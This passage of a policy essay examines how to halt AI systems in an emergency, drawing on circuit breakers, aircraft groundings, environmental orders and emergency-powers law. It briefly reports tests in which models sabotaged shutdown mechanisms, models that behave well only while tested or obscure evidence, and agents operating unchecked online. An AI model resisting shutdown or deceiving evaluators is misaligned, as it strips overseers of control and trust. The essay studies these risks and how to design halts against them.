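The market-wide breaker did not trip again until March 2020, when it tripped four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found no obvious signs in the data that the market had stopped working. Chen thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. If he is right, all four were false alarms. The rule measured how far prices had fallen but not whether people could still trade in an orderly way, and a pandemic was a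 good reason for prices to fall.

China fared worse with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit both limits, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of those two days, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect what shares were worth. Chen points out that China needed a wider limit than the United States because its share prices normally swing more, but it chose a tighter one.

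### The magnet effect

An approaching limit can speed up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen even if nobody panics. The paper's 2017 draft explains the effect using two groups of investors who disagree about a stock's prospects.

The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. This is safe while the market is open, because they can sell a few shares each time the price drops and keep their debts under control. Once trading stops, they cannot sell, whatever the news, and might be unable to repay, so they sell before the halt. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and will do so only at a price they think is fair. The selling pushes the price closer to the limit, which makes a halt more likely and gives the remaining optimists more reason to sell.

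Suppose the optimists think a share is worth $100, the pessimists think it is worth $80, and the optimists own 90% of the wealth. Without a breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two views weighted by wealth, or about $98. At the moment of a halt, it is $80, because only the pessimists' view counts. If each group owned half the wealth, the price without a breaker would be about $90, so the drop would be about $10 instead of $18. The effect is therefore strongest when there are few pessimists, which surprised the economists.

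To test the model, Chen and colleagues used trading data from 2013 to 2020 on futures contracts that track the S&P 500. As the market came closer to a limit, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. These results fit the model, but when the market is close to a 7% fall, it is hard to separate the pull of the limit from the effect of bad news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related pattern in a small group of stocks with individual price ceilings. By one of its measures, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold as the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

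None of this proves that breakers do more harm than good. The model in the draft leaves out panic and poor information, the problems breakers are supposed to solve, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. But the model gives regulators a reason to avoid tight limits. It also gives them a reason not to base a limit on prices recorded before the breaker existed, since those prices will understate how often it will trip. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also found the magnet effect, using a different model, and found that the effect is weaker when the trigger is based on volatility instead of price.

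### Would people rush ahead of an AI halt?

If people expect a halt on an AI model, they may rush to use it before the halt starts. A business might run a month's work overnight. An attacker using the model to find security flaws would have reason to work faster, and a developer might bring forward a release or copy the weights to a data centre abroad. Nobody seems to have measured these effects, so the stock market evidence only suggests that they could happen.

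In a market, selling moves the price towards the limit, but rushing to use an AI model brings a halt closer only if it raises the number that the trigger measures. If a rule halts a model after 1,000 suspicious requests in a day, attackers who expect the halt will send more requests and trigger it sooner. If the trigger is a confirmed finding, such as proof that someone has stolen the weights, people may still rush to use the model, but the extra traffic will not bring the halt closer.

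A trigger based on harm creates a different problem. If a company has found that its system caused $90 million in damage, just short of the $100 million threshold in H.R. 9917, it has a reason not to look for more.

Keeping the trigger secret would reduce the rush, but it would also give users less time to prepare. In June, users of Anthropic's models had no time to stockpile answers or arrange a replacement. A better option may be to publish the trigger and freeze the most dangerous activities at the first warning. For example, officials could bar the developer from moving the weights while they decide whether to halt the model. Chen's advice about wide limits also applies here. If the wholesaler's agent normally makes more errors in the weeks before Christmas, a limit based on its July error rate will stop it every December.

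### Six places to stop a running agent

Whoever starts the halt has to choose where to apply it. Perez identifies six places, and different companies usually control them. "The program" in the table is the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests.

| Where the halt applies | What it stops | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
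| Connections to tools and services | The agent's use of a particular tool | The program may retry or find another route | The business using the agent |
| The program's server | The program | A copy may start elsewhere | That business or its cloud company |
| The model's servers | Answers to new requests | The program, with its earlier requests under way | The model's provider |
| The chips | Computing on those chips | Work on other machines | The chip maker or a regulator |
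| The power supply | The local equipment | Effects on other firms' systems | The utility or data centre |

If the model's provider cuts off the wholesaler's agent, for instance, the program may still place orders the model requested a minute earlier. If the wholesaler shuts down the program instead, the model remains available to all its other users, which is good only if the fault was in the program. A halt can also close a channel between agents. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components, so closing that channel would have disrupted them as a group.

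A halt order to one company may therefore miss most of the activity. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none that provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. Voluntary cooperation can partly help. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything. Perez would let a government agency order the companies that host models and supply computing power to interrupt a specified activity.

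The best places to stop an agent are outside the model, because a model may not obey an instruction to stop. In tests of thirteen models from 2025, some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of them resisted more often when their developer's standing instructions told them to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a more realistic set. Revoking an agent's credentials works whether or not the model cooperates. Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), blocks the credentials an agent needs, and an operator can apply it to a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account.

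### Graduated measures and sequenced shutdown

Graduated measures make a false alarm less harmful, so officials may be willing to use them on weaker evidence. OpenAI took such measures in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the level of cyber-attack ability that the company classes as critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

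A partial halt works only if the company can separate what must stop from what may continue, which Anthropic could not do in June. Before an emergency, regulators should ask each company to demonstrate what it can stop without stopping the rest. This will cost money, and existing systems may lack the necessary controls, as the lawyer Monique Bhargava notes in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

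In a *sequenced shutdown*, operators stop the parts of a system in a planned order because stopping everything at once could cause harm. If a chemical plant loses its controls in the middle of a reaction, pressure can build until the plant releases toxic gas. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

A system can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 a fire broke out on a parked oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut down the locomotive, as railway instructions directed, but its engine had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

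The wholesaler should first revoke its agent's permission to place orders and edit records, which stops new damage within seconds and destroys nothing. The wholesaler can then save the logs, cancel the orders still waiting at suppliers, and shut down the program. Cutting the power first might corrupt the logs that show which orders to cancel. Revoking permissions first also matters if the agent might resist, because it could otherwise act during a slow shutdown. Neither H.R. 9917 nor California's vetoed SB 1047 specifies the order of the steps, according to Perez, although SB 1047 did require developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

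### Who should hold the trigger

The main dispute over H.R. 9917 is whether the government should have this power. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* sets out the objections of Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. He considers a government switch over any information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the switch fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion. Companies might treat the legal minimum as safe enough and stop competing on safety, and Chinese developers would not have to comply.

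An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory switch would give attackers a weakness to exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, and proposes mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. The malware in the Saudi plant shows that attackers do target safety controls, which is a good reason to protect the switch, but chemical plants have kept their automatic shutdowns.

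Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 does name an official and define the incidents that permit an order. The criticism is stronger on what would be shut off, because the bill lets the Secretary order any proportionate action and does not say how to coordinate the companies that control different parts of an agent.

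Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so the government needs clear authority to stop one that goes wrong. His office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. ControlAI, a campaign group that endorsed the bill, adds in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who spots a serious problem in a rival's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator might also have to stop several companies at once, and no infrastructure for this exists.

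The Hugging Face attack partly supports Thierer on speed. Until OpenAI traced the agents, officials would not have known which company to order to stop. The case is better evidence for requiring companies to be able to stop their own systems, which the bill would also do, than for letting the government order a halt. A government order would matter more if a company knew about the danger and refused to act, or if several companies had to stop together. American companies would probably lose little of their lead over foreign competitors in a halt of a few days, but they could lose much of it in a halt of a year.

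The supporters' best reply to the worry about abuse is that the government already has such a power. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the June order revealed enormous power over advanced AI with no coherent framework for when to use it. H.R. 9917 would at least require a defined incident and let a court review the order. But it would amend the Homeland Security Act, not export-control law, so officials who could not meet its conditions might use export controls instead, as they did in June. To answer Thierer's worry, Congress would also have to prevent that.

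## Setting the time limit and what happens when it runs out

Under H.R. 9917, a halt continues if the Secretary of Homeland Security never answers the company's objection. With automatic expiry, the halt instead ends by default, so whoever wants it to continue has to make the case for extending it.

### Who has to act

Suppose a regulator switches off a wholesaler's AI purchasing agent on 1 March. If the order has no end date, the halt continues until someone acts. The wholesaler has to gather evidence that the agent is safe and present it to an official who has other work and little reason to hurry. If the order expires on 15 March, the agent restarts unless the regulator reviews the evidence before then and decides that it still justifies a halt.

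Under a badly designed expiry rule, those who want to extend an emergency measure have to renew it but need little evidence that it is still justified. For example, to renew the US national emergency over Iran each year, the president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress.

American courts are stricter with temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue to prevent harm, sometimes before the other side has had a chance to speak. Under Rule 65 of the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2010), an applicant seeking an order without notice must give sworn facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. The order lapses after 14 days at most. A judge can extend it for a similar period, but only for good cause and with the reasons on record. The court must hold a full hearing as early as possible and must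 dissolve the order if the party that obtained it doesn't press its case there.

The applicant normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The US government is exempt, so an agency that halts an AI system by mistake has no deposit at stake and loses very little by extending the halt another week. When a government requests the order, the time limit has to provide some of the protection against mistakes that the deposit provides in private disputes.

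Expiry may also make it easier for an official who fears blame to let a halt end. Officials have to sign a release to lift an open-ended order, but they can end an expiring one by not renewing it. People might still blame them, but it is easier to defend a decision that there were no grounds for an extension than a declaration that the system was safe.

### Time limits in existing law

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, reproduced in the United States Code's *Emergency powers* (2011), gives the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a power that resembles a halt order. When pollution poses an imminent and substantial danger, the EPA can ask a court to stop it or, if a lawsuit would be too slow, issue its own order. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows it.

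Until 1990 a section 303 order lasted 24 hours, or 48 if the agency sued within the first 24. Congress then extended the limit to 60 days, perhaps because a day is hardly enough time to prepare a federal lawsuit. It also relaxed the agency's duty to check its facts. The agency once had to consult state and local authorities to confirm its information, but now it only has to attempt to confirm it.

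Article 36 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, creates a crisis mechanism. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA* explains that the European Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether they are contributing to a serious threat and to take proportionate measures against it. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from a board of national regulators. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* reports that the measures cannot last more than three months, and suggests that lawmakers may have added this limit because civil society groups had complained that there was none. The full text of the Act, published by the Council of the European Union, also provides for an extension.

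| Power | First period | Extension | Who decides on the extension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary restraining order, issued without notice | Up to 14 days | One, for a similar period, or longer if the restrained party agrees | A judge | United States Code |
| Clean Air Act section 303 order | Up to 60 days | 14 days, then as long as the court allows | The agency gets the 14 days by suing; a court decides on the rest | United States Code |
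| Crisis measures under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act | Up to three months | One, of up to three months | The European Commission, on the board's recommendation | DSA Observatory; Council of the European Union |

The limits seem to reflect how long the next decision takes to prepare. A judge can hold a hearing within two weeks, while an environmental agency has to inspect a plant and write a complaint. Article 36 covers a whole continent and requires regulators from many countries to confer. Its longer period also does less damage than a halt of the same length would, because companies keep running and largely choose their own measures.

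If the June 2026 order against Anthropic had carried a 14-day limit, it would have expired on 26 June, the day Commerce Secretary Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. The limit might have changed little for that model, but Lutnick would have had to justify keeping Fable 5 offline. A 60-day limit would have expired on 11 August, six weeks after he withdrew the controls.

### Working out an interval

A simple calculation shows what the right review interval depends on. Suppose officials review a halt every T days, and each review costs c. Each day the halt continues after the danger has passed costs k in lost work. If the danger has a chance λ of ending on any given day, it lasts 1/λ days on average.

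While the danger lasts, officials will hold about 1/(λT) reviews, at a total cost of c/(λT). The danger will then end somewhere between two reviews, on average about halfway, so the halt will continue for roughly T/2 needless days, at a cost of kT/2. The total is

c/(λT) + kT/2.

A longer interval saves money on reviews but adds needless days. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

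T = √(2c/(λk)).

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a review costs $5 million, a needless day of halting costs $10 million, and the danger lasts 40 days on average. Then the best interval, T, is √40, or about 6 days. Halving or doubling that interval raises the total cost by only a quarter, so a legislature that is unsure of the figures can still choose a reasonable limit.

Smaller systems need less frequent reviews if the cost of a halt falls faster than the cost of a review. If the wholesaler loses $20,000 a day and a review of its agent costs $50,000, the interval between reviews is about 14 days.

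So far the calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that each review has a 2% chance of wrongly ending a halt that is still needed, at a loss of $2 billion. That adds an expected $40 million to the cost of each review, which becomes $45 million instead of $5 million, and T rises to √360, or about 19 days. With a review every 6 days, a 40-day danger gives the reviewers six or so chances to make the mistake, and the risk that they make it at some point is around 12%. With a review every 19 days, they have about two chances and the risk is around 4%. (The formula becomes less accurate as T approaches the length of the danger. A more exact calculation gives just under 18 days.)

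Very short limits can therefore be dangerous. If the feared loss were $200 billion, the best interval would be more than three months. But improving the reviews may be better than holding fewer of them. Suppose officials in the $2 billion case doubled spending on each review to $10 million, which reduced the chance of a wrongful restart to 0.2%. The best interval would then be about 11 days, and the expected total cost would fall from about $190 million to about $106 million.

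The calculation assumes that the danger is equally likely to end on any day, but a fault in a model usually lasts until someone repairs it, and the time limit may affect how hard the company tries to do so. It also treats each review as an independent chance of error. If the tests cannot detect a particular fault, a second review with the same tests will miss it too. Finally, the calculation leaves out mistaken extensions of a halt, which would raise the number of needless days above T/2.

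The daily cost k may not stay constant either. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, new permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The blowout itself probably drove away some of this business. But a company that loses its customers during a halt doesn't get them back the day it ends. This is a reason to review a halt more often as such losses get closer.

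Finally, a total in dollars doesn't show who bears the losses. Needless days of halt mostly hurt the company and its users, while a wrongful restart may harm people who never used the system. Someone who thinks bystanders' safety should count for more than a company's revenue will want to give the $2 billion more weight, which makes the interval longer.

### When the date passes and the danger remains

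The main objection to automatic expiry for AI is that a dangerous model does not become safe because a date passes.

Part of the danger lies outside the model, though, and can change. If a model is dangerous because it finds flaws in software, a few weeks give the software's makers time to fix them. The official who in June wanted the government to harden its own security first had roughly this in mind. A halt on one model also protects people less once other companies' models can do the same things. But officials can't know in advance whether any of this will happen by the expiry date, so a drafter has to decide what happens if nobody renews the order by then.

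#### Restart by lapse

The simplest default is that the system may run again when the time limit runs out. This gives the most protection against officials who let a halt drag on, and it protects small companies as much as those that can afford lobbyists.

With automatic expiry, an order can lapse for reasons unrelated to safety. The responsible official may have resigned, or a panel may be deadlocked. The company may also prefer to wait, since it has little reason to start a proper repair that would take six weeks if it knows the order will lapse in two.

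Suppose an order lapses by oversight, and officials need 30 days to notice and correct it. Keeping a safe system off for that time costs $300 million at $10 million a day, while restarting an unsafe one may cost $2 billion. Restarting is then the better default only if the chance of that loss is below 15%, or below 0.15% if the feared loss is $200 billion. For the wholesaler, 30 days offline cost $600,000. If its suppliers will not ship more than $1 million of goods without checking, restarting is better unless the chance of losing the full $1 million is above 60%.

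The right default when a halt expires depends on how bad an accident could be. Automatic restart suits systems that can do only limited, repairable damage.

It can also suit an order meant to give lawmakers or regulators time to write a permanent rule. After the Lac-Mégantic train disaster in July 2013, Transport Canada issued an emergency directive that, among other things, barred railways from leaving locomotives attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main track. According to Perez, the directive ran until the end of 31 December. Unattended oil trains would be just as dangerous after that date, so it makes sense only as a deadline for replacing the directive with a permanent rule.

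#### Restart on evidence

The Federal Aviation Administration lifted its open-ended grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, once Boeing had redesigned the aircraft to the agency's satisfaction. Investigators had traced the problem to flight-control software called MCAS and how it interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so Boeing had to change the software and pilots needed new training. At the same time as it lifted the grounding, the agency issued a directive listing the work each aircraft needed "before further flight", which allowed airlines that finished the work earlier to resume flying earlier.

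The agency had used a similar rule in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two lithium-ion battery incidents. Airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had modified the battery system using an approved method. Perez notes that neither grounding order made the aircraft's return depend on completing the accident investigation.

This is encouraging for AI, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. If a restart required a complete explanation, few halted models would run again. A regulator can instead ask for proof that a particular danger is under control. Fable 5 came back in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported jailbreak, even though nobody had worked out how the model functions internally.

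However, evidence about AI is weaker than evidence about aircraft, because a capable model, unlike an aeroplane, may behave well only while it is being tested. Anthropic's safety policy warns that future systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at obscuring evidence, and it recommends very high standards of evidence in response. Perez considers this a poor answer, because a system that can obscure evidence may also be able to meet a high standard.

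AI also has fewer people who can check the evidence. Airlines have their own engineers who can challenge the manufacturer, and accident investigators are independent of both. A business that uses an AI model usually can't inspect it, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one, so both depend on what the developer tells them.

For these reasons, restart conditions should rely where possible on controls outside the model. The wholesaler could add a rule to its ordinary purchasing software that rejects any order more than twice the usual size. An inspector can test that rule in an afternoon without trusting the agent. Such a rule would not help much with a model whose answers are themselves dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon. Controls for that kind of model would have to limit who can use it and what they can ask.

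If a system can restart only on evidence, it also stays off when nobody looks at the evidence. China's aviation regulator did not clear the 737 MAX to return until December 2021, more than a year after the American regulator did. It may have had technical reasons, but many observers suspected the trade dispute between the two countries played a part. In the meantime, airlines that had met all the American requirements still could not fly the aircraft in China.

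#### Letting the order lapse while the conditions remain

A drafter can combine the two defaults so that the official's control over the system ends when the emergency order expires, but the operator must still meet certain conditions before restarting it.

The 2021 halt of an American oil refinery shows how this can work. Early that year, the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, had a series of accidents that released oil and polluted the air, and many residents said they had become ill. On 14 May the EPA issued a section 303 order. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay*, the order required the company to stop refining, commission audits of the plant and submit a plan to correct any problems they found. The order would last 60 days, or less if the agency decided sooner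 that refining could resume.

The government sued on 12 July, a day before the order was due to expire, and so obtained the 14-day extension. On the same day it filed an agreement with the company, which set out what had to happen before any restart. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Stipulation* (2021) includes these terms:

- The company gives the government and the court at least 90 days' notice.
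- By the same date, it submits a plan that addresses every finding of the audits and states which repairs it must complete first.
- It installs air monitors at nine named sites and has them running at least 30 days before the restart.
- It completes all measures necessary to eliminate any imminent and substantial danger.

These terms did not depend on the emergency order remaining in force. They were also narrower than a total shutdown, because the company could still operate its oil terminal and supply electricity and drinking water to the site and nearby workers' homes.

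The deadline seems to have helped. It forced the government to go to court or give up the order, and by the time the case reached court, the two sides had agreed on what a safe restart would require. Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to work that out in private, with no deadline and no court.

But Limetree Bay was an easy case. The company gave up little by agreeing, because it had begun to idle the refinery two days before the EPA's order and said it had no current plans to restart. A company losing $10 million a day would have fought harder over the terms. The last condition is nearly as vague as the finding that justified the order. It's easy to check whether an air monitor is running, but people can argue for years about whether a danger has been eliminated. It helped that the agreement was before a court, which could settle such an argument.

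The notice period would have to be much shorter for AI. At $10 million a day, 90 days' notice costs $900 million, while ten days' costs $100 million. A workable rule might let the company restart ten days after it submits sworn evidence that it has met the conditions, unless the regulator persuades a judge or an independent panel that the evidence is inadequate. If the regulator did nothing, the system would restart, but someone at the company would already have risked prosecution by swearing that the conditions had been met.

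A sworn statement is useful only if someone can check it. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete its models, it relied on the company's statement, made under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. Perez points out that an outsider cannot easily confirm a deletion. Checking that a new safeguard works is easier than checking that no copies of a deleted file remain, but the regulator still needs access to the system, so the halt order should grant that access from the start.

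Even ten days of silence may be too weak a safeguard for the most dangerous systems. For these, the law could require explicit approval before a restart, set a deadline for that decision, and let the company go straight to court if the deadline passes. Some proposals for computer chips go further and use licences that lapse unless renewed, so the system stops if nobody acts.

### The case for a halt with no end date

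In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue for a halt with no end date. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI activities worldwide. If governments used it, they would deal with any immediate emergency, then pause development for months or years while preparing a longer moratorium. The moratorium might last for decades and would end only when there was "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe.

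Barnett and Scher believe that AI systems much more capable than people would, by default, escape human control and probably cause human extinction. To prevent this, developers would need to understand and shape the goals of such systems. Barnett and Scher think the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for doing so and has probably not yet identified all the problems. If they are right, nobody can say how long the solutions will take, so any expiry date would be a guess, and there would be no chance to correct one set too early.

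In the interval calculation, the loss from a wrongful restart is so large that avoiding needless days of halt could not justify even a small chance of it. The danger might also grow during the halt. Barnett and Scher note that if algorithms keep improving, more and more of the world's existing hardware will be powerful enough for dangerous work. They want a moratorium that can survive a change of government and is more durable than the nuclear deal with Iran. An expiry date would make it easy for each new government to leave, and every company and country would know when to be ready to race.

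The proposed moratorium would have no fixed end date, but its scope could change. Barnett and Scher would allow specialised systems, for example in biology and medicine, and would permit more as understanding improved. They also raise the possibility of a single, closely monitored international project to develop advanced AI. With these exceptions, the moratorium would give up fewer of AI's benefits than a complete stop, and people could gather some of the evidence needed to lift the moratorium.

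Much depends on whether they are right about the danger. Someone who thinks that developers will learn to control advanced systems as they build them, or that a serious failure would be recoverable, has less reason to accept a halt that could outlast a generation. But even if they are right, their argument supports an open-ended moratorium better than an open-ended emergency order. Governments would adopt a moratorium by treaty, after public debate, based on a general case about a technology, whereas one official can issue an emergency order overnight on preliminary evidence about one system. It is reasonable to let a moratorium last until the world's governments change their minds, and to give an emergency order an end date so that someone has to check whether the evidence was sound. An emergency order could keep a system off while a legislature considers a longer ban.

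The strongest argument against an open-ended halt is that the body that ordered it can prolong it indefinitely if it also judges whether the conditions for a restart are met. No test can prove that a catastrophe will never happen, so it can always ask for another. Perez criticises AI laws that leave a company to judge whether its own system has become dangerous enough to stop. An open-ended halt has the same weakness, because the regulator judges whether its own order should continue.

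Barnett and Scher describe centralised control of computing power as a major risk for authoritarian control. They rate the risk of the world getting stuck with a bad political order as medium, both under their plan and under today's light regulation. They also acknowledge that false alarms could be costly, and they leave open how to balance them against missed dangers. Their main safeguard against abuse is to have many countries control the Off Switch together, under a treaty with the same obligations for all.

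Shared control makes it harder for one country to use a halt against its rivals, but it can make the halt easier or harder to end, depending on whether the halt expires by default. Barnett and Scher mention the UN Security Council as one body that might hold the power. Any of the Council's five permanent members could use its veto to prolong a halt that lasted until the Council voted to lift it, or to end one that expired unless the Council voted to renew it. The Council's sanctions on Iraq, imposed in 1990, had no end date, and the United States and Britain were able to keep them in place through the decade although other members wanted to ease them.

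A drafter can reduce this problem without setting a date for the restart. The order can list the restart conditions when it is issued, or within a few days if the emergency leaves no time. Each condition should be something the operator can do, which would rule out a condition like securing the government's own computers. The regulator could add conditions later only in response to new evidence, and someone other than the regulator would decide whether the operator had met them all.

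This fails if nobody knows what evidence would show that a system is safe, which is the situation that worries Barnett and Scher. An official in that situation should say openly that there is no known way to make the system safe and ask the legislature for a ban, rather than invent conditions that nobody can meet. If the legislature refuses, the system may restart with the danger unresolved. But elected lawmakers should decide whether to impose an indefinite ban, and an emergency order only has to last long enough for them to decide.

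## Raising the approval threshold at each renewal

An expiry date makes officials decide whether a halt should continue, but they can keep deciding that it should. Ackerman gives the example of Israel, which has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration lasts at most a year, but parliament can renew it by a simple majority as often as it likes. If each renewal required a larger majority than the last, a bare majority would no longer be able to keep extending the emergency.

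### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman designed his version, the "supermajoritarian escalator", for the months after a terrorist attack, when the police may detain hundreds of people on suspicion. A president or prime minister could act alone for a week, or for up to two weeks if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. An emergency that lasted a year would need about six votes, the last three at 80%. In a shorter account of the proposal for The American Prospect, he wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details".

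He argues that detaining people without the usual evidence becomes a greater wrong the longer it lasts, since six months in a cell disrupts a life far more than a week does. He also thinks that if the same bare majority repeatedly approves an emergency, people stop seeing it as exceptional.

The other reasons concern incentives. Governments like to campaign as the country's protectors, which is harder if the emergency continues only because the opposition keeps voting for it. A president who will need 70% or 80% of the vote in a few months also has a reason to use the powers carefully from the start. Doubters can support the emergency at first, when a simple majority would pass it without them, which makes it politically easier to say later that they have backed it twice and it should now end.

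Ackerman checked whether Congress had enough potential doubters to block a renewal. When renewal requires 80% approval, 88 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives could block it. Around the time of the September 11 attacks, 115 members sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80% of fifteen issues, according to the group's scorecard.

Ackerman expects that no modern society could sustain 80% support for long unless terrorists kept striking. The French emergency that began in 2015 partly contradicts this. In December 2016, thirteen months after the Paris attacks, the National Assembly extended it again by 288 votes to 32, or 90% of the votes cast. France had suffered another major attack in Nice that July, so this case may fit his exception for repeated attacks. But many deputies stayed away, and if the law had required even a simple majority of all 577 members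 instead of votes cast, the extension would have failed by one vote.

Anyone drafting a threshold for AI halts has to choose between a percentage of all members and a percentage of those present. In a body of 100 with ten absent, 80% of all members means 80 of the 90 present, or 89%. Counting all members prevents a small turnout from renewing a halt, but it also lets opponents end one by staying away.

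Ackerman prefers a rising approval threshold to a fixed maximum duration. Poland's constitution, for example, allows an emergency of ninety days and one extension of sixty, after which the emergency must end even if the danger continues. He thinks that such a limit encourages officials to break the law when the danger outlasts it. With a fixed maximum on AI halts, an official who still had good evidence of danger on the last day would have to let the system restart or find some other legal pretext to keep it off.

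### What the critics say

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, accept that repeated votes settle in practice what counts as an emergency, which is hard to define. But they doubt that legislators would deliberate as calmly as Ackerman hopes. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions, they point out that people often hide their doubts when most others seem to disagree, and that like-minded groups drift towards more extreme versions of their existing beliefs. Repeated deliberation and supermajority rules may both make this worse. The wavering legislators who should end an emergency might instead join the growing consensus.

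They report that Ackerman answered in *This Is Not a War* that such findings apply better to juries than to legislatures, and they concede that nobody can know in advance. If he is right, the worry is more serious for AI halts, because a dozen experts in a closed room are more like a jury than a parliament is.

Tribe and Gudridge also complain that Ackerman's emergency is "short when it needs to be long". They think preventing terrorism mostly takes narrow powers that officials can use every day, such as better handling of information. Likewise, if an AI model has a lasting fault, a narrow permanent rule, such as a ban on connecting it to payment systems, may do more good than six months of total shutdown with no restrictions afterwards.

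Minow (2006), in *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies*, doubts that a rising threshold would hold when first needed. If an ordinary statute set it, a simple majority could repeal it when the supermajority vote came due. She also denies that fear fades with time. She cites the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance. Congress passed it weeks after September 11 and renewed it with broader powers in 2006.

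The House votes on that law weaken her second point. The House passed the original act by 357 to 66 (84%), but the main renewal bill in December 2005 by only 251 to 174 (59%). Under Ackerman's escalator, the renewal would have failed even at the 60% step. The Senate backed it by 89 to 10, and some House members may have voted no only because they knew it would pass anyway. But opposition in the House had clearly grown, and the bill still passed there because it needed only a simple majority.

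Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his own solution. A proposal is self-defeating if, by its author's own account, the motives of the people who must carry it out would stop them from doing so. Politicians who exploit panic do seem unlikely to limit their own power. This is less of a problem if the legislature passes the rule in a calm period, when members don't know whether they will want to extend or end the next emergency.

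Vermeule and Posner (2006) argue in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democracy is no more likely to fail during emergencies than in normal times. In their earlier article, they questioned whether any mechanism makes emergency powers ratchet upwards. If they are right, a rising threshold would end justified emergencies along with abuses. Vermeule (2008) offers a better test than how long an emergency has lasted. He asks whether the executive has more power than a legislature would grant if it updated its view of the risk as evidence came in. By that test, a halt that has lasted sixty days is still justified if a legislator who had read the latest results would order it now.

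*The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a New Republic review of a study by Melissa Schwartzberg, also objects on principle, arguing that supermajority rules are suspect in a democracy committed to the equal dignity of voters. At an 80% threshold, one vote against renewal counts for as much as four votes in favour.

American law instead lets a minority in Congress keep an emergency going if the president supports it. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to restore its own oversight, according to the Cato Institute. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two-thirds required. A supermajority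 requirement therefore makes emergencies easier to end if they lapse when a vote fails, as under Ackerman's rule, and harder to end if they continue, as under American law.

### South Africa's section 37

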